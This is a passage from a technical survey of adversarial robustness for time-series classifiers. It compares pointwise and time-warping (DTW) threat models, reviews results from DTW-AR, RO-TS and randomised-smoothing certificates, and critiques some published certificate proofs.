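A network that is robust to ℓ∞ changes should therefore also withstand small warps of slow, smooth signals, such as a gradual trend. For signals with sharp spikes, such as heartbeats, G can be as large as the spike, so ℓ∞ robustness doesn't guarantee robustness to small warps. A convolutional network may still classify a signal correctly when a spike moves, but because of its sliding filters rather than its ℓ∞ robustness.

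Even for smooth signals, the common budget of 0.1 covers only very small time shifts. It covers shifts of up to 0.8 of a step on the sine wave above, or almost eight steps if the wave repeats every 500 readings instead. Sampling the same signal twice as often doesn't help, because it halves the slope per step but doubles the number of steps in a given delay.

The prediction is weaker for ℓ2, which adds up small changes along the whole series. Over 100 readings, shifting the sine wave by two steps produces an ℓ2 change of 1.77, more than the 1.41 from moving the spike. The sine wave changes less only relative to its own norm. The shift is 25% of its norm of 7.07, compared with 141% for the spike.

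The slope bound extends to a DTW ball if warping is limited to a band of w steps. Each new reading is then paired with an original reading at most w steps away and differs from it by at most the DTW budget ε. It therefore differs from the original reading at its own position by at most ε + w·G. With ε = 0.1 and a band of two steps, the DTW ball around the sine wave lies inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.36. Without a band, a value can move any distance in time, so w·G no longer limits the change. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) uses a related containment in ℓ2 to convert ℓ2 certificates into DTW ones.

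A small pointwise change can also be a warp that alters the true class. If the P wave in a heart recording rises 0.2 above a flat baseline, shifting it in time by any amount changes each reading by at most 0.2. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 around that recording may therefore contain a recording with a delay long enough to count as heart block.

### What containment leaves open

Containment is useful only if the larger set is reasonable to defend. An ℓ∞ ball needs a radius of 1 to contain a one-step shift of a spike of height 1, and a ball that large also contains the flat line left when the spike is removed. If the spike defines the class, no accurate classifier could be robust to the whole ball. A defender who cares about such shifts needs a threat model that bounds the size of the shift directly.

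Budgets are also hard to compare when neither perturbation set contains the other. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, using five types of attack on images. One was elastic deformation, which moves pixels much as a time warp moves readings. They recommend testing each attack over a range of budgets, which should start where adversarial training barely reduces accuracy on clean images and end where the attack substantially reduces the accuracy of adversarially trained networks or confuses people. When they deliberately chose mismatched ranges, the elastic and ℓ1 attacks looked stronger than over the full ranges.

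Even when one perturbation set contains another, an attack may also fail to search the larger set effectively. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that gradient-based methods work well within norm balls but cannot reliably identify the most damaging rotations and translations of an image. For a uniform delay, an evaluator can avoid this problem by testing every whole-step shift, which takes only 11 tests for a limit of five steps in either direction. Local warps allow far too many combinations to test them all.

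Training on DTW-AR examples can also miss the ℓ2 ball, even though the DTW ball contains it, because the α₂ term steers examples away from the ℓ2 ball. Belkhouja and colleagues found that training only on examples with α₂ above zero gave the worst results, because training then included no examples close to the original in ℓ2. With α₂ set to zero, the network did about as well against norm-based attacks as with a mixture of values, but it couldn't withstand all the DTW-AR attacks. They therefore trained with values from 0 to 1. The mixture covers more of the DTW ball than either setting alone, but no finite collection of examples covers all of it.

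The network itself can provide some robustness to perturbations outside the source set used in training. Dai and colleagues divide a network into a feature extractor and a classifier. They define the variation V of a perturbation set as the largest distance between the features of any two inputs in the set, averaged over the data. Suppose that moving the features by 1 changes the classifier's output by at most σ, and that changing that output by 1 changes the loss by at most ρ. Then moving from the source set to a larger target set raises the worst-case loss by at most ρ·σ·V, where V is measured on the target set.

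A network whose features hardly change when a spike moves could therefore resist warps without having trained on them. However, a defender who doesn't know the target set can't measure V on it. Dai and colleagues instead assume that a known function relates the variation on the source set to the variation on the target. That assumption is demanding for pointwise changes and time warps. In the pulse example, the classifier that reads only the third value has a variation of at most 0.2 over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, but a one-step warp changes that value by 1.

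## Does robustness carry over between threat models in experiments?

When neither of two perturbation sets contains the other, researchers have to test whether a defence against one works against the other. In 2019, Kang, Sun and colleagues ran 32 attacks of five types on adversarially trained image networks, using 100 classes from ImageNet. Training against one type didn't always protect against another, and sometimes it made the network more vulnerable.

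Much of the evidence for time series comes from the Washington State University group that developed DTW-AR and TSA-STAT. *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) introduced the training method RO-TS, which, like DTW-AR, compares series by aligning them in time.

Many of these tests are static, meaning that the attack has no access to the defended network. A successful static attack still reveals a weakness, because an attacker with full access could submit the same examples. But a failed attack may show only that the examples don't transfer between networks.

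On one dataset, Belkhouja and Doppa's TSA-STAT examples made an undefended LSTM predict the attacker's chosen label only 5.7% of the time. A defended network that resisted 94% of such examples might therefore be no more robust than an undefended one.

| Defence | Attack | Source of the examples | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LSTM) | TSA-STAT | Undefended convolutional network | CharacterTrajectories, CylinderBellFunnel | Chosen label on 5.7% and 89% |
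| FGSM or PGD training (LSTM) | DTW-AR | Undefended convolutional network | Five multichannel datasets | Chosen label on 54–95%, against 65–98% without the defence |
| FGSM or PGD training (transformer) | DTW-AR | Undefended convolutional network | Same five | Chosen label on 64–95%, against 73–95% without the defence |
| FGSM, PGD, C&W or stability training (convolutional) | DTW-AR | Undefended convolutional network | Multichannel archive | Effective in most cases, 50% or less in some |
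| DTW-AR training | FGSM, PGD | Undefended network, successful examples only | Multichannel archive | Attacks failed on almost every dataset |
| DTW-AR training | Random warps | No network involved | Five multichannel datasets | Accuracy 38–93%, against 42–98% on clean series |
| Random-warp training | DTW-AR | Not stated | Same five | Accuracy 20–52% |
| RO-TS training | FGSM, PGD, Gaussian noise | Not stated | Nine datasets | Usually more accurate than FGSM or PGD training |
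| ℓp-certified smoothing | DTW attack, budget 1.0 | Not stated | Four anomaly-detection datasets | F1 0.392–0.761, against 0.084–0.694 without the defence |
| DTW-certified smoothing | DTW attack, budget 1.0 | Not stated | Same four | F1 0.464–0.948 |

### Pointwise training against DTW-AR

To test DTW-AR, Belkhouja and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network with a single layer of 66 filters, each 12 steps long. They gave the resulting examples to networks trained on FGSM, PGD or C&W examples. They also tested stability training, which penalises a network if a little random noise in the input changes its output.

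The paper describes DTW-AR as highly effective against most of these networks. On some datasets, DTW-AR produced the chosen label at most half the time, but FGSM, PGD and C&W did no better there. The paper plots these results and gives exact figures for two other architectures, an LSTM and a transformer. In the table, "success" is the share of DTW-AR examples that received the chosen label.

| Dataset | LSTM: clean accuracy | Success, undefended | Success, PGD-trained | Transformer: clean accuracy | Success, undefended | Success, PGD-trained |
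|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 26% | 97% | 93% | 22% | 95% | 95% |
| Epilepsy | 61% | 89% | 75% | 61% | 85% | 65% |
| ERing | 74% | 98% | 91% | 38% | 73% | 69% |
| Heartbeat | 73% | 65% | 55% | 71% | 91% | 85% |
| RacketSports | 86% | 91% | 85% | 66% | 73% | 66% |

On average, PGD training reduced DTW-AR's success rate from 88% to 80% on the LSTM and from 83% to 76% on the transformer. FGSM training gave results within four percentage points of these. The undefended networks serve as a control, since they show how well the examples transfer to the same architecture. Pointwise training protected only slightly against DTW-AR, and an attacker with access to the trained networks could have succeeded at least as often.

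The PGD training may have been weak. Belkhouja and colleagues kept ε below 1 but don't give its exact value. They describe the defence as adding attacked series to the training data. A network trained on new adversarial examples in every batch might have resisted more of the DTW-AR examples.

The examples also transferred surprisingly well. In nine of the ten undefended cases, the network gave attacked series the attacker's label more often than it gave clean series their correct label. In ERing, a set of hand gestures, the LSTM classified 74% of the clean series correctly but gave 98% of the attacked ones the attacker's label. One reason may be the margin of 5 in DTW-AR's classification loss, which is intended to help the examples fool other networks. Because the attack has no budget, it may also have changed some examples so much that they truly belong to the target class, which would make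 the attacker's label correct.

DTW-AR also evaded the adversarially trained networks better with the α₂ penalty, which discourages examples that stay close to the original reading by reading, than without it. Belkhouja and colleagues conclude that norm-based training leaves blind spots outside the Euclidean neighbourhood of each series. But the penalty also encourages larger changes, which might fool more networks whatever their direction. Comparing examples with and without the penalty at equal DTW distances would separate the two effects.

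Robustness may not carry over even between two attacks based on DTW. Belkhouja and colleagues replaced the ℓ2 distance in the C&W attack with Soft-DTW and trained networks on the resulting examples. DTW-AR still fooled those networks, but networks trained on DTW-AR examples resisted the Soft-DTW attack. This is probably because the Soft-DTW search returns only one example per series, so training on its examples covers less of the DTW ball.

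### DTW training against pointwise attacks

For the reverse test, Belkhouja and colleagues trained the convolutional network on DTW-AR examples with various penalty weights. They attacked the original network with FGSM, PGD, C&W and DTW-AR, kept only the examples that fooled it, and measured how often the newly trained network gave these examples their original labels. FGSM and PGD examples fooled the new network on almost no dataset. It also resisted examples from the generator of Karim and colleagues.

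Testing only on examples that fooled the original network favours any second network, defended or not. Suppose 100 PGD examples fool the original network, but another undefended network with different random starting weights classifies 70 of them correctly. If the DTW-AR-trained network classifies 90 correctly, the defence accounts for 20 of those and the change of network for the other 70. A score of 90% can't be interpreted as robustness without either this comparison or PGD examples made on the trained network itself.

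Another experiment compared DTW-AR training with training on random warps. To make a random warp, Belkhouja and colleagues deleted random time steps and resampled the rest to the original length. The table gives the percentage of series that each network classified correctly.

| Dataset | Random-warp training: clean | Random warps | DTW-AR | DTW-AR training: clean | Random warps | DTW-AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
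| AtrialFibrillation | 42 | 42 | 29 | 42 | 38 | 82 |
| Epilepsy | 90 | 90 | 26 | 98 | 93 | 96 |
| ERing | 90 | 89 | 43 | 96 | 90 | 99 |
| Heartbeat | 70 | 68 | 20 | 75 | 72 | 96 |
| RacketSports | 86 | 83 | 52 | 86 | 80 | 92 |

Training on random warps did little to protect the networks against DTW-AR, which changes values as well as timing and searches for harmful changes instead of drawing them at random. Random warps still lowered the accuracy of the networks trained on DTW-AR by 3 to 6 percentage points, compared with 0 to 3 points for those trained on random warps. Both kinds of network still averaged about 75% accuracy on randomly warped series, because DTW-AR training had raised accuracy on clean series.

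On four of the five datasets, the DTW-AR-trained network did better on DTW-AR examples than on clean series. On AtrialFibrillation, its accuracy was 42% on clean series and 82% on DTW-AR examples. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so these figures aren't robust accuracy. The researchers may again have kept only examples that had fooled the original network, which may have removed the hardest series.

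Another possible explanation is that the attack revealed the correct class. Heartbeat has two classes, so an attack that aims for a wrong label always pushes a series towards the class it doesn't belong to. A network that learns to recognise this push can predict the opposite class without using the heart sound, which would explain an accuracy of 96% on attacked series and only 75% on clean ones. An attacker who knew this could add signs of a push towards the true class and make the network predict the wrong one. Belkhouja and colleagues kept ε small for FGSM and PGD partly to avoid leaking label information.

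### RO-TS: training with every alignment

DTW uses only the best alignment between two series. RO-TS uses the global alignment kernel (GAK), which adds up a contribution from every alignment path P:

k(X, X′) = Σ_P exp( −dist_P(X, X′) / ν )

D_GAK(X, X′) = −ν · log k(X, X′)

Paths with a small total distance contribute most, and a smaller ν increases the best path's share. For example, three paths align the series 0, 1 with the series 0, 2. Their total absolute differences are 1, 2 and 3, so the DTW distance, without a root, is 1. With ν = 1, the paths contribute 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which sum to 0.553 and give a D_GAK of 0.59. With ν = 0.1, the best path contributes almost all of the sum, and D_GAK is 1.00.

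Belkhouja and colleagues prove that D_GAK never exceeds the DTW distance and falls short of it by at most ν times the logarithm of the number of alignment paths, so GAK closely approximates DTW when ν is small enough. In the experiments, however, ν depended on typical distances in the training data. Two series of 97 steps have about 10⁷² alignment paths, which puts the upper bound on the gap at about 166ν. Robustness to the GAK-based attacker therefore does not guarantee robustness to perturbations within a DTW ball.

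The training objective has the same structure as ordinary adversarial training:

min over θ of the average over i of max over aᵢ of [ L(θ, Xᵢ + aᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · log k(Xᵢ, Xᵢ + aᵢ) ]

The attacker chooses the perturbation aᵢ to raise the loss on training series i. The second term falls as the perturbed series becomes harder to align with the original, so it discourages large changes, but it sets no fixed budget. Training proceeds as follows:

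1. Store one perturbation for each training series, starting at zero.
2. Draw a small batch of series and update the network's weights to lower the loss on their perturbed versions.
3. Draw some random alignment paths for each series in the batch, and use them to update a running estimate of k.
4. Move the stored perturbations in the direction that raises the objective under the new weights.

The running estimate is needed because the gradient of log k is the gradient of k divided by k, and dividing by a noisy estimate biases the result. If two samples give k = 1 and k = 3, the average of 1/k is 0.67, but 1 divided by the average k is 0.5. Combining samples over many iterations reduces this bias. Belkhouja and colleagues also prove that the procedure converges if a small gradient always means the objective is near its optimum. Deep networks may not satisfy this condition, but in practice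 the objective levelled off within about 150 iterations on most datasets.

The paper reports sampling 15% of all alignments, which can't be literally true because even the 30-step series in RacketSports have more than 10²¹ alignment paths. The percentage must refer to a much smaller pool.

Belkhouja and colleagues tested the trained networks with FGSM, PGD and Gaussian noise on nine datasets and averaged ten runs. RO-TS usually gave higher accuracy than training on FGSM or PGD examples, and it beat stability training on most datasets. They didn't test a warping attack, so the results show only whether training with alignments helps against pointwise changes. They also don't specify whether they ran FGSM and PGD directly against each trained network.

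PGD training did worse than RO-TS against PGD itself, which is odd because, with matching budgets, PGD training optimises the network for exactly this test. The baseline may have used too small an ε, or a fixed set of examples that the network learned to recognise.

A fairer comparison replaces GAK with ℓ2 distance and keeps the rest of RO-TS the same. The GAK version was much more robust than the ℓ2 version on ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports, and about as robust on SyntheticControl and ArticularyWordRecognition. This suggests that the distance used in training matters even against pointwise attacks.

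However, the two versions may also have trained on perturbations of different sizes. GAK divides each path's distance by ν before the penalty weight λ applies. If ν is 10 and the ℓ2 version doesn't divide its distance, the same λ penalises a given distance ten times less under GAK, so the attacker can make larger changes during training. Choosing λ so that both versions produce perturbations of equal ℓ2 size would show how much of the gain comes from alignment.

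### A DTW attack on certified detectors

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues compared defences for anomaly detection, in which a network gives each window of readings a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The detector, COUTA, read windows of 50 steps. Both defended versions used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and combines the outputs. One version had a certificate for changes limited by an ℓp norm, and the other for changes limited by DTW distance.

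The attack was DTW-AR with a DTW budget of 1.0. The table gives F1 scores. The last column comes from a separate set of results for the same detector and defence.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | ℓp-certified, attacked | DTW-certified, attacked | DTW-certified, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 | 0.706 |
| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 | 0.624 |
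| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 | 0.598 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 | 0.949 |

Under DTW attacks, the ℓp-certified detector beat the undefended one on three of the four datasets, so a defence designed for pointwise changes seems to help against these attacks too. The DTW-certified detector did best on all four. Liu and colleagues conclude that effective defence in time-series anomaly detection needs guarantees based on DTW.

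The certificate can't have caused the difference, because it only describes which changes leave a detector's decision the same. Liu and colleagues derive the DTW radius from an ℓ2 radius for the same smoothed detector, so the "DTW-certified" detector is also ℓ2-certified. If both versions had used identical smoothing, they would have had the same F1 scores on the same attacked series, apart from random variation in the noise.

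Nor was the attack within the range of the certificates. At the default noise level, COUTA's largest certified DTW radius was 0.53 on MSL and smaller on the other three datasets, well below the attack's budget of 1.0. (The paper's text gives the average radius as 0.5, but its table gives averages between 0.06 and 0.18 for these datasets.)

The gap must therefore come from how the two versions smooth the scores, or from how the researchers ran the comparison. The ℓp baseline follows the standard method for numerical outputs, which averages the scores of noisy copies. The DTW version passes each noisy copy through a denoiser and takes the median of 1,000 scores. Suppose five copies score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 21, and the alarm threshold is 3. The mean is 5, which raises an alarm, but the median is 1, which does not. Liu and colleagues chose the median because anomaly scores have no upper limit and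 extreme values can distort the mean. The denoiser may also remove part of the attacker's perturbation.

These changes affect performance even without an attack. On UCR-1, the DTW-certified detector scored 0.949 without an attack, much higher than the undefended detector, and lost only 0.001 under attack. The paper doesn't report how the ℓp-certified detector performed without an attack, so its lower score of 0.761 under attack may be due as much to poor detection in general as to weaker robustness.

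A modest number of false alarms could also account for that gap. The F1 score is "point-adjusted", meaning a whole anomalous stretch counts as found if the detector flags any part of it. About 618 of UCR-1's 44,795 steps are anomalous. If they form one stretch and both certified detectors found it, an F1 of 0.948 corresponds to about 68 false alarms and 0.761 to about 388. The difference is about 320 false alarms among some 44,000 normal steps, and a median that ignores extreme scores could plausibly prevent them.

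The other gaps are smaller and may partly reflect variation between runs. On MSL, the DTW-certified detector scored higher under attack than without one, which an effective attack shouldn't cause. On SMD, the undefended detector's F1 score without an attack is 0.575 in one set of results and 0.675 in the other, a larger difference than the 0.072 between the two certified versions under attack.

Liu and colleagues also don't say whether the attacker made new examples for each defence. Against a smoothed detector, an adaptive attacker would average gradients over many noisy copies and pass them through the denoiser. Examples made on the undefended detector are likely to do less damage. The DTW version's extra processing may protect it more from such examples than from an attacker who accounts for that processing.

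### Does protection against fast changes leave slow ones?

Image research also suggests that a defence can improve robustness at some frequencies while reducing it at others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that training classifiers with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples improved robustness to corruptions concentrated at high frequencies but reduced it for those at low frequencies, such as changes in contrast. These were ordinary image corruptions, not attacks optimised against the classifier.

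A similar trade-off could be serious for heart recordings, where Tiwari found perturbations at 0–5 Hz the most damaging. PGD training might protect a heart classifier against high-frequency perturbations but leave it more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. The DTW-AR and RO-TS experiments can't show whether this happens, because they included no attacks limited to a frequency band.

Fink and colleagues used the same kind of noise in all their tests before and after fine-tuning. Extending that design to several threat models would mean attacking both the original and the fine-tuned network with pointwise noise, slow waves, fast waves and time warps, and making new adversarial examples for each network. Each attack should cover a range of budgets, as Kang and colleagues advise, because a defence may help against small warps but fail against larger ones.

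## Can one defence cover several threat models?

A defender can try to cover several threat models by training a network on adversarial examples from each perturbation set, or by proving that no change within one set alters the prediction and then showing that this set contains others. Training works with sets of any shape but, unlike a proof, guarantees nothing. For time series, however, proofs cover few kinds of change, and some published proofs don't establish everything claimed for them.

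### Training on several attacks at once

Ordinary adversarial training looks for one harmful version of each series, inside one perturbation set. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh extended it to several sets S₁, …, Sₖ in two ways. The trainer can average the losses that the attacks reach:

min over θ of the average over (X, y) of [ (1/k) · Σᵢ max over X′ in Sᵢ of L(θ, X′, y) ]

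Or the trainer can use only the most damaging attack on each series:

min over θ of the average over (X, y) of [ max over i of max over X′ in Sᵢ of L(θ, X′, y) ]

Suppose a pointwise attack raises the loss on a series to 0.4 and a time warp raises it to 1.6. Training on the average loss uses both examples, for a loss of 1.0, while training on the maximum uses only the warp, for a loss of 1.6. The maximum matches an attacker who can pick the most damaging type of attack for each series, but it gives little training against an attack that rarely does the most damage.

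Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) combine the attacks inside each step of PGD instead:

1. From the current point, take one step suited to each norm.
2. Project each result onto the ball for that norm.
3. Keep whichever candidate has the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

The search can begin in the direction that suits ℓ∞ and finish in the one that suits ℓ2. This requires a projection onto each threat model's set of allowed perturbations, which exists for norm balls and frequency bands. Time warps are harder, because after one pointwise step the series may no longer be a warp of the original, and there is no simple way to find the nearest warp. The average and worst-case objectives avoid this problem because each attack runs separately, but training then takes roughly as much computation as all the attacks together.

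A defender should measure the share of series that withstand every attack. If 80 of 100 series withstand pointwise changes and 70 withstand warps, between 50 and 70 withstand both, so the average of 75 overstates robustness to both. Even the share that withstands every attack may overstate robustness, because an attacker can mix the types. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that combine weaker versions of each type, which for a time series could mean half the permitted shift plus half the permitted noise. A network can withstand either attack at full strength and still fail against the mixture.

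In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, networks trained on several attacks were less robust to each one than networks trained on that attack alone. They used their impossibility proof for noise and moved features to model the conflict between ℓ∞ changes and rotations of an image.

These experiments all used images. The closest time-series work covers only parts of the problem. Belkhouja and colleagues trained on DTW-AR examples with a range of penalty weights, but these all come from one family of attacks. Lee and colleagues combined adversarial changes to values and timing in TADA, but didn't test the result against an attacker. A direct test would be to train one classifier on pointwise, band-limited and warping attacks, then attack it with each type alone and with mixtures.

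### One network for many budgets

Even within one norm, a single training budget doesn't suit every attack. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained image classifiers at different ℓ∞ budgets and tested each classifier against attacks at all of those budgets. They then built a network that takes the budget ε as a second input and uses it to rescale its internal signals. During training, ε varies from batch to batch, and the network and the attacker receive the same value. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD.

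| Training | No attack | ε = 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ε = 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| ε = 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Mixed budgets, ordinary network | 87.6% | 83.8% | 78.6% | 67.0% | 39.2% |
| Mixed budgets, network given ε | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

Training at 8/255 also protects against smaller budgets, as expected since the larger budget includes them, but it lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. The network that receives ε avoids most of that loss. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, a larger version of it reached only 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained at that budget.

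The defender doesn't know a real attacker's budget, so they have to guess the value to enter into the network. Hou and Liu report that the network still works when the guess is wrong. Their method varies the size of the attack but not its kind, so a similar network for time series would need inputs for both the noise level and the permitted shift.

### How noise produces a guarantee

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a provable ℓ2 radius. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the series, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes.

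Suppose class A wins a share p of the votes. An attacker who changes the series by an ℓ2 distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by that distance. In the worst case, the network's boundary is flat and at right angles to the move, and A's share falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A keeps more than half of the votes, and so wins, as long as

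r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.4 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.51. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this bound in 2019. It holds for any network because the proof uses only the shape of the noise. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on a single series. The defender must estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

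One ℓ2 certificate can cover several threat models because it covers every perturbation within its radius. A radius of 0.51 covers every band-limited perturbation up to that ℓ2 size and, on a series of 300 readings, every ℓ∞ change of up to about 0.03. It also covers a few time warps. Moving a one-step spike of height h by one step produces an ℓ2 change of 1.41·h, so the certificate covers the move only if the spike is lower than 0.36.

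### A self-ensemble for time-series classifiers

The radius grows with the winning share of the votes, so a network whose answers vary less under noise earns a larger one. Averaging several separately trained networks reduces this variation but multiplies the cost of training. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, get a similar effect from a single network:

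1. During training, add Gaussian noise to each series and set a random tenth of its readings to zero.
2. Before certification, choose five random masks and keep them fixed.
3. For each of 1,000 noisy copies, apply all five masks, average the network's five outputs and cast one vote.
4. Calculate the radius from the shares of the top two classes.

The masks hide either scattered time steps or continuous segments. On the ChlorineConcentration dataset, training five networks took 1,338 units of time, compared with about 275 for the masked network. Certifying each series still takes 5,000 passes through the network.

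The table gives the average certified radius and the accuracy for InceptionTime at σ = 0.4.

| Dataset | One network | Five networks | Scattered masks | Continuous masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.243, 59.5% | 0.361, 61.7% | 0.532, 58.5% | 0.540, 60.4% |
| SyntheticControl | 0.902, 99.7% | 0.912, 99.7% | 0.808, 84.0% | 0.776, 91.0% |
| CBF | 0.979, 100% | 0.981, 100% | 0.978, 99.9% | 0.979, 100% |
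| CricketX | 0.814, 83.1% | 0.862, 84.6% | 0.862, 84.4% | 0.874, 81.5% |

Masking more than doubled the radius on ChlorineConcentration, helped slightly on the CricketX gesture data, made no difference on the simulated CBF data, and made results worse on SyntheticControl. Dong and colleagues also advise against masking for recurrent networks, where a missing value can disrupt everything that follows.

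A poor classifier can have a large average radius. At σ = 1.6 on SyntheticControl, scattered masks raised the radius from 1.18 to 1.47 while accuracy fell from 98.7% to 45.0%. On ChlorineConcentration, raising σ from 0.4 to 1.6 increased the single network's radius from 0.24 to 3.23, but every method's accuracy at the higher σ was about 54% or 55%. A network that gave nearly every series the most common label would produce this pattern, since a classifier that never changes its prediction has an unlimited radius. Some of the gain from masking on that dataset may have the same cause. At σ = 0.2, where the networks were more accurate, masks raised the radius from 0.19 to about 0.25 but lowered accuracy by four to eight points.

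On ChlorineConcentration, PGD attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 changed 98% of the undefended network's predictions, compared with 55% with ordinary smoothing and 24% with scattered masks. At a budget of 1.0, the rates rose to 100%, 96% and 84%. On CricketX at the same budget, smoothing cut the rate from 67% to 32% and masks brought no further improvement, so most of the protection there came from the noise that smoothing adds.

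The absolute radii look slightly too large. If all 1,000 copies vote for one class, the true share is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. Dong and colleagues use an older bound by Bai Li and colleagues (2019), which limits the radius to about 2.03σ. Yet on CBF at σ = 0.1, all four methods have an average radius of 0.248, or 2.48σ. The confidence intervals were probably too narrow. Since all the methods used the same procedure, comparisons between them may still hold.

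### What TSA-STAT's certificate guarantees

An ℓ2 certificate says little about an attacker who may change every reading a lot but must preserve the mean and other statistics. Belkhouja and Doppa therefore derived a certificate for their own threat model. Their algorithm adds two kinds of Gaussian noise to the series. One has a mean of zero, and the other has a mean of μ, a constant offset for each channel. The algorithm takes thousands of votes under each and declines to certify if the winners differ. Otherwise it returns a bound δ:

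δ² = max over α of (2 / (α·s)) · ( −ln( 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2Q ) )

Q = [ (p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)) / 2 ]^(1/(1−α))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two largest vote shares, and s is the sum of all entries in the noise covariance matrix. The argument uses the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the offset moves the noise distribution only slightly, the vote shares can't move far enough to change the winner.

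Belkhouja and Doppa claim that the network keeps its prediction for every series whose channel means are within δ of the original's. However, their proof compares two distributions that differ by a constant offset, so at most it shows that adding such an offset leaves the vote unchanged. A rising trend and its reversal have the same mean, so the claim is false at any δ for a classifier that labels them differently.

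A separate lemma extends the claim to the other statistics through formulas that link them to the mean. But a constant offset doesn't change the standard deviation, skewness or kurtosis, so a proof about offsets can't show what happens when an attacker changes them.

The formula for offsets has a separate problem, because the paper prints the covariance Σ in place of its inverse. The Rényi divergence between two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance is (α/2)·μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. More noise should make a given offset harder to detect and so increase the certified bound, as in ordinary smoothing, but in the printed formula it reduces the bound. With one channel, a noise variance of 0.1 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the printed formula gives a bound of 3.26, while the inverse gives 0.33. If the algorithm draws fresh noise at every time step, the corrected bound shrinks by a further factor of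 √T, to 0.03 for a series of 128 steps.

Belkhouja and Doppa observed that their certified accuracy fell faster as the noise grew, and concluded that the inputs were unstable under stronger noise. But the printed formula would lower the accuracy curves even if the inputs were stable. They also use the vote shares without a confidence interval, and if every vote agrees, they return the size of the offset they tested. Their result that about 28% of WISDM series have a bound of at least 1 is therefore not a proven guarantee, even for offsets.

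Ordinary randomised smoothing can guarantee robustness to a constant offset. Adding δ to every reading of a single-channel series of length T produces a perturbation with ℓ2 norm δ·√T, so a certified ℓ2 radius r covers every offset up to r/√T.

### From an ℓ2 radius to a DTW radius

Liu and colleagues presented the first certificate for DTW distance at NeurIPS 2025 and posted the paper in May 2026. The certificate applies to anomaly detectors.

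The first stage, percentile smoothing, takes a percentile of the scores of many noisy copies, normally the median. A change of ℓ2 size r can raise the median at most to the original Φ(r/σ) percentile and lower it at most to the original Φ(−r/σ) percentile. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, these are the 84th and 16th percentiles. If the 84th percentile of the original scores is below the threshold, no change of ℓ2 size up to 0.5 can cause a false alarm. With 1,000 copies, the defender has to check roughly the 877th-lowest score, rather than the 841st, to be 99.9% sure that it is at least as high as the true 84th percentile.

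The second stage uses the Keogh envelope. At each time step, the envelope runs from the lowest to the highest reading of X within w steps, where w is the warping band. DTW can match a new reading only with an original one inside that range. If the new reading lies outside the envelope by an amount oᵢ, it adds at least oᵢ² to the total, whatever the alignment. This gives a lower bound on the DTW distance:

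LB(X, X′) = √( Σ oᵢ² ) ≤ DTW(X, X′)

A lemma joins the two stages. Let e be the smallest value of LB over all series more than r from X in ℓ2. Any series whose DTW distance from X is below e then lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius r, where the smoothing certificate already applies.

To find e, let Δᵢ be the distance from Xᵢ to the farther edge of the envelope. Let R = √(Σ Δᵢ²), and let M be the largest Δᵢ. If r is at most R, the attacker can travel the whole distance r without leaving the envelope, so the certificate is zero. For larger r, Liu and colleagues print the radius

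e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

### Why the printed DTW radius is too large

The following check isn't in the paper. Each reading can move by at most Δᵢ + oᵢ, so the triangle inequality gives

‖X′ − X‖2 ≤ √( Σ (Δᵢ + oᵢ)² ) ≤ R + LB(X, X′)

A series more than r away from X therefore has a lower bound LB greater than r − R. An attacker can get arbitrarily close to this value by moving every reading to the farther edge of the envelope and then beyond it in proportion to Δᵢ. The lemma thus gives

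e = r − R

The proof in the paper's Appendix B instead uses up the room in every reading and puts the entire overshoot into the reading with the most room. An attack can leave the ℓ2 ball with a smaller perturbation by spreading the overshoot across readings.

If a series has 50 readings that alternate between 0 and 0.05, and the band is at least one step, the envelope runs from 0 to 0.05 everywhere, so M = 0.05 and R = 0.354. For r = 0.5, the printed radius is 0.307, while r − R is 0.146.

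Swapping the two values and overshooting by 0.022 turns each 0 into 0.072 and each 0.05 into −0.022. Every reading moves by 0.072, so the ℓ2 distance is 0.509, outside the certified ball. Matching each new reading with the next original one leaves 49 differences of 0.022 and two of 0.072 at the ends. The DTW distance is therefore at most 0.185, well within the printed radius.

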